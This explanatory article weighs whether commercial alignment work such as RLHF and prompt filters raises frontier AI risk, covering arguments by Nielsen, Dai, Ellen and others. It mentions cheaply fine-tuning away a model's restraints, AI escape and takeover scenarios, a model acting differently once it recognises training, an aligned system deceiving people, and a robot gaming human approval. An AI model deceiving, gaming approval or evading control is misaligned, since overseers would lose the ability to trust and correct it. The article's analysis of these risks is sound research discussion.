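# Indirect effects of commercial alignment work on frontier AI risk

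## What commercial alignment work is and how it could raise risk

Commercial alignment work is any effort to make AI models behave as intended that a company has business reasons to pursue, even if the people doing it also have other motives. Examples include training a chatbot to follow instructions, to stop inventing facts, or to refuse requests that would embarrass its maker. Some of it grew out of research by people mainly concerned about the danger from future, far more capable systems. Researchers who study that danger have disagreed for several years about whether commercial alignment work reduces or increases it.

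The dispute is about how much a model's commercial success speeds up the development of the next one, what safety researchers spend their time on, and how much less cautious buyers and governments become. Hardly anyone involved thinks that a model that does what people ask is worse in itself than one that doesn't.

### Alignment, frontier hazards and business reasons

Alignment means, roughly, getting an AI system to do what people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, took it to mean acting on the user's intentions, both explicit, such as an instruction, and implicit, such as staying truthful and causing no harm. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) separated intent alignment, which is whether the system is trying to do what people want, from competence, which is how well it does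 it. This distinction matters little to a paying customer, because a model that makes up a court ruling is a bad product whichever of the two it lacks.

Frontier hazards are dangers specific to the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of such systems, gives a concrete list. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model's part in the incident must take one of these forms:

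- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of its developer or user

These hazards overlap with everyday product faults. The International AI Safety Report 2026 classes both reliability problems and possible loss of control as malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. One project can also serve both a customer and long-term safety. Anthropic is a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability). Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, described how it runs separate AI models that screen users' prompts for attempts to get round its rules and check the replies of its model, Claude. A bank wants such a filter to stop people from talking the model into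 revealing company secrets, and the same filter hinders someone seeking instructions for a bioweapon.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school that "it's actually really good for business to be safe." She said businesses are risk averse and none of them asks for a model that makes more things up. She also said that safety and business conflict over timing. Anthropic had held back a new class of model, Mythos, from general release because of what it could do in cyberwarfare, and customers wanted it anyway. Withholding a finished model that customers would pay for is not commercial alignment work, unlike work on the filter.

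### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Much of the dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, using a second model that predicts the ratings. After its initial training, or pretraining, a language model has learned only to continue text from the internet, a basic defect that RLHF addresses. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user asks in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and OpenAI's GPT-3 responds with more writing assignments.

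Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Most of the project's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with one answer ranked above the other.

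Those pairs trained the reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, so that the gap between them predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. In a test on raters whose choices were not in the training data, the reward models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time, close to the roughly 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

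In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. No person needs to read these answers. The language model can learn to get high scores in ways no human would endorse, so the training also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows the more the model differs from the version that imitated the contractors.

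Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models.

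These ratings measured usefulness on the kind of prompt that customers send, so they don't show that the small model was more capable in general. The model also wasn't safe in any broad sense. Contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the finished model mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The paper also acknowledges that work on current systems does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, though it describes RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) likewise describes RLHF as both a basic tool for studying alignment and a practical way to align products.

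### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a tax so high that an aligned system loses all performance, where the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Society can either become willing to accept the tax or find ways to lower it.

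In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He wrote that the alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Lost performance worried him most in a competitive market, where customers can switch from a slightly worse but better aligned model to a rival. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He added that the products differed in other ways.

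The performance tax from RLHF turned out to be small, and on most customers' tasks it was negative. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing pretraining text back into the process recovered most of the loss. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, points out that all the major labs had adopted RLHF because it improved their products, including some labs with little apparent interest in alignment. Commenters on the post reasonably objected that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while a safe version of some very powerful future system remains much harder to build than a dangerous one. A low tax on today's chatbots is therefore little evidence that the tax on that future system will be low.

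Safety training can still weaken models that work through a problem at length before answering, as in the experiments reviewed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) measures this effect as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers train and test the model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

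Lowering the alignment tax helps safety methods get adopted. As *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes, developers are more likely to use a technique that is simple to add and leaves capabilities intact. But unreliable models are also hard to sell, which slows deployment. A lower tax makes reliable models easier to produce, so more companies find them worth buying, and the revenue can pay for a larger successor.

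Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of a race that helps to show when this matters. Competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance, which wins the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. A number θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It is high where the safety tax is large, and low or even negative where the market rewards only safe systems, as with self-driving cars. When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely if θ lies below a certain threshold and more likely if it lies above. (The threshold is the rate at which safety improves with computing, divided by the rate at which performance does.)

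The model includes only one kind of safety. Commercial alignment work could plausibly lower θ for invented facts and rude answers while θ stays high for loss of control. More computing power would then make chatbots better behaved and the worst outcomes more likely. This is conjecture, since the model takes θ as given, but it would mean that both sides of the dispute could be right about different hazards.

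### Three indirect routes to higher risk

Commercial alignment work affects risk directly by changing the model's own behaviour, for example by making it invent fewer facts or refuse to help with a pathogen. It affects risk indirectly through how companies, researchers, buyers or governments respond to the work. Critics of the work mostly grant the direct benefits and argue that indirect effects outweigh them.

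Alignment work could also intensify competition by making AI systems easier to sell. Nielsen (2025) makes this case in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks). He argues that alignment keeps increasingly powerful systems acceptable to consumers, governments and the media, which makes them easier to commercialise and brings dangerous capabilities sooner. His main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. ChatGPT's success helped set off a race, though how much of that success RLHF explains is disputed.

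Commercial alignment work can divert attention from other safety work. Nielsen uses the term "market-supplied safety" for the safety work that companies pay for because it helps them sell their products. This work grows as the companies grow, and people come to mistake its size for its importance. Work that no customer pays for, such as new institutions to govern the technology or measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, then gets too little talent and money.

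False assurance arises because RLHF rewards approval, and people can approve of behaviour that isn't good. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand trained by people watching flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Buyers also have a limited view of the systems they judge. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate customers that its models are less risky than competitors'. A customer's good experience with a system's reliability is weak evidence about frontier hazards, but it may lead people to trust the system on both.

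### The counterfactual effect

To judge any of these routes, we need to estimate the work's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a training method lets a company launch a product in November, and a rival would have found the same method by March. The harm from the method is then whatever results from having the product four months earlier. Defenders of RLHF, including Christiano, argue that others would have developed it anyway. Benefits should be judged the same way. If customers would have forced every lab to fix invented facts within the year, the researcher who fixed them first gets credit for only a few months of better answers.

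The answer also depends on whether one researcher or a whole field is making the choice. A lab can hire someone else when one researcher leaves, but replacements are much harder to find when a whole field declines to do a kind of work. This creates a tension between two of the arguments against commercial alignment work. If companies can easily replace a researcher, one who joins them barely speeds up the race but is still unavailable for neglected work elsewhere. The researcher's effect on the race is large when companies would struggle to find a replacement. The competition argument is therefore strongest where the market would not have supplied the work by itself, while the case for moving one more researcher elsewhere is strongest where it would.

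Whether commercial alignment work raises frontier AI risk depends on several factual questions. How much sooner has alignment work brought powerful AI? Do developers respond to better safety by taking more risk? Does commercial demand pull researchers away from frontier hazards, or train people who later work on them? Do commercially aligned models look safer than they are? Would the failures that this work prevents have led anyone to slow down?

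## The argument that alignment work brings dangerous AI sooner

Most warnings about artificial superintelligence concern machines escaping human control, and alignment research is the obvious remedy for that danger. Nielsen thinks the deeper danger is the power that such systems confer, whether people or the machines themselves use it. In a talk from April 2025 and a postscript he added that June, he argues that alignment does not remove this danger and makes it arrive sooner.

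His case comes down to four premises:

1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use, because the knowledge that yields cures also yields weapons. Superintelligence would therefore confer enormous destructive power, whoever controls it.
2. Alignment makes AI systems widely acceptable, which attracts money and talent, so superintelligence arrives sooner.
3. Aligning one system does not restrain the others. Militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals can strip the restraints from a model, or use the same techniques to build one with different aims.
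4. Markets don't pay for many of the protections this would require, and the institutions that could provide them adapt slowly.

He concludes that one more person working on alignment will usually do less good than one working on those missing protections, and may well do harm. He accepts that alignment reduces some risks, but denies that his argument means he would prefer uncontrolled superintelligence.

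Nielsen's position has hardened over time. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without them, bombs would explode at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. But he was "genuinely torn", because he thought researchers learn fastest by working on real systems and may need that work to have any chance of building safe ones. By June 2025 he believed that many of the people doing alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

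### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The first premise draws on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

To illustrate how a discovery could be catastrophic, Bostrom imagines that anyone in the 1930s could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate all the glass, but people would still have learned the method, and many cities would have been destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance.

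Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

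Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilization is doomed, since better policing and global governance could take the world out of the default condition.

Nielsen worries about a more extreme version, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and easy to follow. His candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also imagines a planet with carbon dioxide for air and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires, and the idea of their planet burning would seem absurd to them. But burning magnesium can pull oxygen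 out of carbon dioxide, so anyone who worked out the chemistry could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark.

The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but it isn't evidence that ours is. Nielsen calls roughly the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and he thinks much of the disagreement about existential risk depends on which view people hold. In a friendly world, getting aligned superintelligence sooner mostly means getting its benefits sooner, so his case against alignment work largely fails.

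Even in a vulnerable world, an earlier arrival does harm only if people would have used the extra time to prepare. Nielsen thinks defences depend on institutions, which move much more slowly than AI. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he notes that alignment work speeds up the market for advanced AI, which in turn speeds up work on governance. If most preparation starts only when the technology looks close, an arrival two years earlier takes away less than two years of preparation. He would rather have progress on governance determine how fast the market moves.

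### Market-supplied safety and its limits

In the 2024 essay, Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers face an immediate danger that they can see, as with aircraft, and badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. He defines the non-market parts of safety as those that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. One of his examples is seat belt laws, which many carmakers opposed for a long time.

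Nielsen compares RLHF to refrigerator manufacturers' switch from ammonia to CFCs, a fix that customers wanted but that created a danger they couldn't see. Ammonia sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs solved that problem but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments had to agree on a treaty to stop it. Nielsen argues that RLHF similarly removes the rudeness and wild answers that users notice, but speeds the arrival of capabilities that could hurt people who never bought the product.

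The two kinds of safety overlap in practice. Prompt filters, for example, serve both banks and biosecurity, and a company might pay for protection against a catastrophe just to avoid being blamed for one. Nielsen expects this overlap to be limited in the long run because the fastest-growing companies will dominate. Inside those companies, safety work that slows growth will tend to lose out to safety work that helps it, whatever the staff intend.

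Nielsen's main analogy for the resulting mistake is a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to make the Olympic team. Strengthening them is sensible and helps for a while, but an athlete who pursues arm strength blindly ends up a worse swimmer. Arm strength stands for alignment, and the race stands for making superintelligence safe for humanity. High salaries make the mistake worse, as if someone were paying every aspiring swimmer a fortune to do bicep curls. The analogy explains how people can overinvest in one part of a goal. It doesn't explain how alignment work could bring dangerous AI sooner, since stronger arms don't make the race happen earlier.

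Nielsen proposes separating useful work from harmful work by asking whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always the better choice at the margin. A cheaper version of RLHF clearly strengthens the companies, while better screening of synthetic DNA orders builds capacity elsewhere. An independent test for dangerous capabilities is harder to classify, because it gives governments a way to check on a lab, but a good result also helps the lab sell its model. Nielsen admits that his own work faces a related difficulty, because efforts to improve governance and defence will rely more and more on AI and so will probably strengthen the companies too.

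### How easily people can remove a model's restraints

Nielsen bases the claim that alignment won't stay in place on an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group. As Nielsen describes it, participants in a hackathon tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus by asking openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, a language model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The ordinary version usually refused. The researchers had trained the other version further to remove its restraints, which cost only a few hundred dollars, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information.

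Nielsen acknowledges that participants could have found the information in other ways, perhaps more slowly. The method also requires access to the weights, which many companies keep secret. He replies that secrecy gains little time, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. GPT-3 was huge and expensive in 2020, but within four years many open models were far better, and some were cheap to train. The know-how spreads, and companies find it harder to keep secret than the weights.

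He also sees a lasting difference between building a capable system and restraining it. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and success can be tested against reality. Restraining a system depends on agreement about what it should refuse to do, and the Russian government and a Californian company would disagree about that.

A model's restraints can be removed, which is good evidence that aligning the leading models won't protect the world by itself. It is much weaker evidence that alignment work adds to the danger, since a model with its restraints removed is generally no more dangerous than one that never had any. Any added harm has to come mostly from alignment work speeding up AI development, and researchers disagree about how much it has done so. The exception is that alignment techniques also make a model more useful to whoever trains it, so a military or a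 terrorist group could use them to get more obedient help with a weapon.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence would leave the world exposed

Nielsen's argument would hold even if every lab's systems did exactly what their owners wanted, so it is hard to answer with better alignment techniques. But it also commits him to the claim that aligned superintelligence would leave the world vulnerable.

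Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, challenged this by raising the possibility of a singleton, a single system or organisation so dominant that nobody can oppose it. Byrnes argued that if the world is heading for a singleton, alignment is the goal after all, because everything depends on the singleton's goals. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that companies are likely to keep supplying plenty of it. He added that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely but also brought it closer in time, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

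His answer shifts the question from whether alignment matters to whether it is in short supply, and it works only if the market supplies the kind of alignment a singleton would need. Customers pay for a model that follows their instructions this year. A singleton would have to stay well disposed towards people after they could no longer correct it, and no customer can test for that before buying. Byrnes's scenario is therefore a reason to fund alignment research that companies would otherwise neglect. This is compatible with Nielsen's advice to avoid market-supplied safety, but it narrows that advice considerably, because the advice might then not apply to much alignment research.

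Other critics suggested that an aligned system could keep the world safe. One reader of Nielsen's essay on the forum LessWrong proposed aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader noted that people foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and argued that a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too. But if one system refuses, a determined person may be able to turn to another. The proposal would therefore answer Nielsen's argument only if the aligned system also stopped other people from building or using unrestrained ones.

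Chris Leong, replying to Nielsen on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that the defences Nielsen favours only delay the problem, whereas an aligned superintelligence might offer a stable solution because it could be more reliable than any human institution. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter replied that a system this strong would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. Another suggested instructing the system to preserve them and to intervene only against existential or near-existential threats.

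Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a blog post responding to Nielsen, argues that an aligned system that counted mass death as a great loss might hide its discoveries from people, and even deceive them so that they didn't make the same discoveries. People would be well looked after, rather like pets, but would no longer run their own affairs. People also disagree too deeply about values for any system to be aligned with all of them. These are serious objections to wanting such a future, but the post concedes that an aligned system could prevent ruin. Nielsen makes a similar exception for a single organisation that rises to "totalitarian dominance" with an aligned superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, the world would then have left the semi-anarchic default condition, but people would have lost a great deal of freedom.

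Aligned systems might also defend the world without ruling it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers whether they could hold off hostile AI that is capable of taking over. It judges that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, and that the balance elsewhere is unclear or depends on the context. An attacking system could hack servers and steal money, while defenders would have to obey the law but would have better access to funds, public trust and help from the authorities. An attacker might need to win in only one field, if that field is enough for a takeover. The post concludes that an existential threat could remain even after researchers had solved alignment, though it calls its ratings of each field speculative.

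Another forum user, Sharmake, thought alignment was still beneficial on balance, though no longer the top priority. Sharmake doubted that any plausible technology other than biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, could be a recipe for ruin. But biotechnology is the field where attackers seem to have the greatest advantage. Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest if several groups reach superintelligence at about the same time and biology continues to favour the attacker, and weakest if one well-aligned system gets there with a long lead.

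### What *Which Future?* adds

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) extends the argument to AI that designs biological molecules, using the example of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the broad group of organisms that includes humans, and the model performs very badly when asked for a virus that infects people. They released the model and its training code, and cautioned that further training might undo this precaution. Gene therapy companies have a good reason to do such training, because they need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system. Unlike most chatbot customers, some of the most valuable customers in this market therefore want the guardrails removed.

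In the same essay, Nielsen treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 nobody could have threatened humanity's survival. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources, and bioengineering now plausibly lets much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction. This makes his argument easier to defend, because it requires AI to make destruction easier more quickly than society can improve its defences, rather than requiring a single cheap recipe for ruin to exist.

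He also believes that nearly all of the frontier labs' technical alignment work serves their business goals. Much of it could also reduce the risk of losing control, which he still regards as a real danger.

The essay compares aligning a powerful AI system to making "safe" matches. Societies mostly control fire through building materials, inspections, alarms and fire services. The United States spent an estimated $273 billion on such protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires, according to figures Nielsen cited earlier. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", which aims to make the world outside the system safe, and he considers governance and policy only a small part of it. The comparison is a little inexact because a model, unlike a match, can refuse a harmful use, at least until someone retrains it. Nielsen goes further and calls the idea of a powerful and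 stably aligned system an oxymoron. The experiments on removing restraints don't establish this, since they only show what people can do with models whose weights they already have.

### What Nielsen recommends and where he is unsure

Nielsen advises working on non-market safety and, as far as possible, avoiding work that meets market demand. Non-market safety could mean governance, a pause or slowdown in AI development, or new institutions to manage technology. He also supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

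One of Nielsen's more specific proposals is a tax on AI danger, so that developers would pay for the harm their systems might do to others. He concedes that nobody knows how to set the rate. Even for carbon dioxide, whose effects scientists understand far better, official US estimates of the harm per tonne went from about $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He suggests starting with narrower taxes, for instance on security vulnerabilities.

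*Which Future?* gives more attention to surveillance, which has been important to fire, aviation and nuclear safety. Nielsen wants surveillance that limits the power of those who run it, such as encrypted screening of DNA orders. He says that current understanding isn't enough to design a whole system like this, and that a badly designed one could lead to authoritarianism.

When asked what people should do instead of alignment, Nielsen began his answer with "I wish I knew." He sees many small steps worth taking but no complete route to safety. He tentatively favours openly released models because they spread power more widely and outsiders can test them more thoroughly, even though people can remove their safeguards.

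In *Which Future?*, Nielsen recalls taking part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then deciding to stop working on neural networks and declining any further involvement. He still has doubts about that choice and wonders whether working towards superintelligence might be the only way to help create a good future.

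## The argument that fixing visible problems removes reasons to wait

While Nielsen's argument applies even to well-aligned systems, Wei Dai (2025) considers systems that still have safety problems, only some of which company leaders and governments can see. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues that they will probably hold a system back while they can see something seriously wrong with it, so fixing the visible problems brings its release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones.

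### Legible and illegible problems

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy a system, or let anyone else deploy it, while such a problem appears unsolved. They may well go ahead without a solution if the problem is illegible, meaning that it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai's examples of the most legible problems include a chatbot that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build bioweapons on demand. He suggests that the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI is probably "wokeness".

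Suppose a company's new system has a visible problem that will take three years to solve and a hidden one that will take five. The company releases the system after three years with the hidden problem unsolved. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in two years, the company releases the system a year earlier, after a year less work on the hidden problem. If someone instead convinces the company's leaders that the hidden problem is real, they wait five years and release the system with both problems solved.

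This is why Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, and better than working directly on a solution. While a problem remains obscure, researchers are unlikely to both solve it and get the solution into a deployed system. These problems are also neglected, because funders and other researchers tend to overlook them just as leaders do.

The example also shows a limit to the argument. If leaders wait until every visible problem is fixed, the release date depends on the one that takes longest to fix, and fixing the others sooner doesn't change it. Stopping a chatbot from being rude would bring forward the release of a dangerous system only if rudeness were the last problem delaying it.

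Work on a problem can change from helpful to harmful once leaders understand the problem, if other problems remain hidden. Dai therefore wants organisations to be ready to change direction. He thinks MIRI, a research institute that now campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. After a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to wait, even though other dangers would remain unsolved.

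### Dai's examples of hidden problems

Dai left examples of illegible problems out of the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss them as not real problems. After many people asked, he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* five days later. The list includes these dangers:

- AI could give people enormous power, for example over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and the power could corrupt them or reveal how bad their values already were.
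- Human morality may often come from contests for status that amplify arbitrary values, so an AI that acted on it could produce frightening results.
- AI systems could manipulate people, intentionally or not.
- Very capable AI systems could coordinate so well that large organisations gain a growing advantage over small ones, which would concentrate wealth and power.
- AI systems that help with safety research could be bad at philosophy and lead people into catastrophic mistakes.

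Most of these could happen with a model that follows instructions perfectly. Other entries concern decision theory, the foundations of ethics and weaknesses in particular alignment proposals.

Bad philosophical reasoning by an AI is a danger that can stay hidden. In the discussion under the follow-up post, Dai worries that making an AI look philosophically competent is much easier than making it competent. A customer can run a model's code to see if it works, but has no comparable test for a moral argument.

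Dai writes that it is hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making all these problems legible. He suggests it may be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see. They would then have a reason not to base their decisions only on the problems they can see, even if they never understood the others.

One commenter on the list suggested ranking the problems by how plausibly each could lead to catastrophe even with an AI that is aligned in the ordinary sense and accepts correction. The commenter argued that a problem probably matters less if nobody has found a clear route from it to disaster after years of discussion. In another exchange, under the original post, participants raised the possibility of leaving most of the philosophical questions until after people have built an AI they can correct. These are reasonable objections to the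 most abstract entries, but they are weaker against manipulation or concentrated power, where the harm is easy to describe and could prevent later corrections.

### Why commercial alignment work is mostly on legible problems

Customers complain about invented facts and offensive replies, but not about the effect of extreme power on human character. Dai says that alignment work at AI labs "almost by definition" addresses legible problems. He makes exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different, and for those trying to make hidden problems clear to their colleagues.

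Some legible problems, such as the danger of Mythos in cyberwarfare, have no customers asking for a solution. Commercial alignment work therefore addresses only some of the problems that Dai's argument covers.

When a visible problem would keep a product from selling, the argument doesn't depend much on how cautious leaders are. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby won't sell, so even a reckless manufacturer has to fix it first. Customers' refusal to buy the robot causes the delay, which ends once the robot is good enough for them.

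Commercial work could also be a necessary step towards solving less visible problems. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Christiano, who defended RLHF partly as preparation for scalable alignment, meaning methods that would keep working on much more capable systems. Dai questions how much the later work depends on the earlier work and how promising the existing methods are. He also asks whether some problems are even less visible than scalable alignment, and therefore safer and more valuable to work on. But if the later work does depend on the earlier work, neglecting the visible problem would also delay work on the less visible one.

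### Gradual and sudden failures

An earlier version of the argument, from 2022, depends on whether AI failures come gradually or all at once. Its premise is that people who release a dangerous system bear only a small part of the harm, so they will accept more risk than is good for everyone else.

To take some invented numbers, suppose a company would release a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not one with a 20% chance. Safety research that lowers the risk from 20% to 4% then leads to a release that would not otherwise have happened. The system is much safer, but the world is in more danger than if the system had stayed in the lab. The company could also underestimate the risk, especially if its earlier products had worked well.

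If failures come gradually, any safety research reduces the harm. Sudden failures are more troubling, such as those that might occur if a model becomes much more dangerous when it learns to recognise that it is in training. Safety work on weaker models could make them reliable and profitable, and so encourage their developer to build and release a stronger one that fails catastrophically.

Alignment research is most likely to do harm if failures are sudden, alignment is very hard and the people in charge don't realise how hard it is. In that case, a little more work barely improves the chance of a safe system but makes the release of an unsafe one noticeably more likely. If success and failure are about equally likely, the same amount of work could be extremely valuable, even if failures are sudden.

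Companies have good reason to stop their own chatbots from making racist remarks, so an outside researcher who helps adds little. They have less reason to pay for general theory about very powerful systems, because everyone could use the results, so outside work on theory adds more. It could also do more harm if the theory turned out to be the missing step that made a dangerous system profitable.

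### Perceived and actual safety

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes a related argument about safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the discussion under the post, Ellen distinguishes how safe a system is from how safe outsiders believe it is. Labs need investors, customers and regulators to let them continue, so they benefit from looking safe.

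Ellen thinks that safety researchers can't keep up with the rate at which labs are scaling general-purpose systems, so their work adds almost nothing to actual safety. It does fix problems that customers notice and helps labs present themselves as moving responsibly towards a safe future system. Outsiders then have less reason to restrict the labs, although he believes restrictions would do much more for safety. He would welcome lab staff who narrowed what the systems are for, as designers of cars and medical devices do.

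Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to Ellen, took the central claim to be that better work by a lab's safety team raises the lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, and Ellen accepted this summary. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion seemed to follow, but he found the argument "kinda galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to trust easily, and doubted the premise. He thought imperfect safety methods might work for long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems. He also thought a team monitoring dangerous capabilities could make a lab look less safe. Ellen replied that such a team is great marketing, because having one implies the lab's products could become extremely powerful.

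Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a lab that loses its best safety researchers may become less safe while looking about as safe to them as before. Ellen called this a fair argument. On the LessWrong copy of the post, another commenter similarly argued that someone less qualified would fill the job and the lab would keep advertising its concern for safety.

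These replies are strong objections to Ellen's advice to individual researchers, but weaker ones to the claim about safety teams as a whole, because outsiders would notice if a lab had no safety team. Derek Shiller, another commenter, asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen said it depends on the work, but he would prefer that labs leave nearly ceremonial roles unfilled and openly admit that they are scaling recklessly.

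A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that a project can do more harm than good if people think it reduces risk far more than it does and no one corrects them. This makes the perceived-safety argument a test for particular projects rather than a case against safety work in general. It also suggests that researchers could be open about how little a project achieves instead of abandoning it.

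Dai's argument holds even if leaders correctly believe that researchers have solved the visible problem. Their mistake is to treat that as a sufficient reason to go ahead.

### Wentworth's objection and Dai's reply

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Dai's post that he almost agreed, but his main worry is that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. His central example is RLHF. He isn't very concerned that progress on legible problems will give people unfounded confidence and use up the remaining time.

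Training on human approval can make faults harder to see, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp objects. Whether it also hides faults in commercially aligned language models is a separate factual question. If it does, the harm comes from the models' own behaviour and would occur even if no company released anything sooner.

Wentworth was also suspicious of the form of Dai's argument, which is that a plainly good change will cause other people to do something bad, so nobody should make the change. He noted that the standard reply is "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response instead of giving up the good change. He didn't necessarily endorse either reply.

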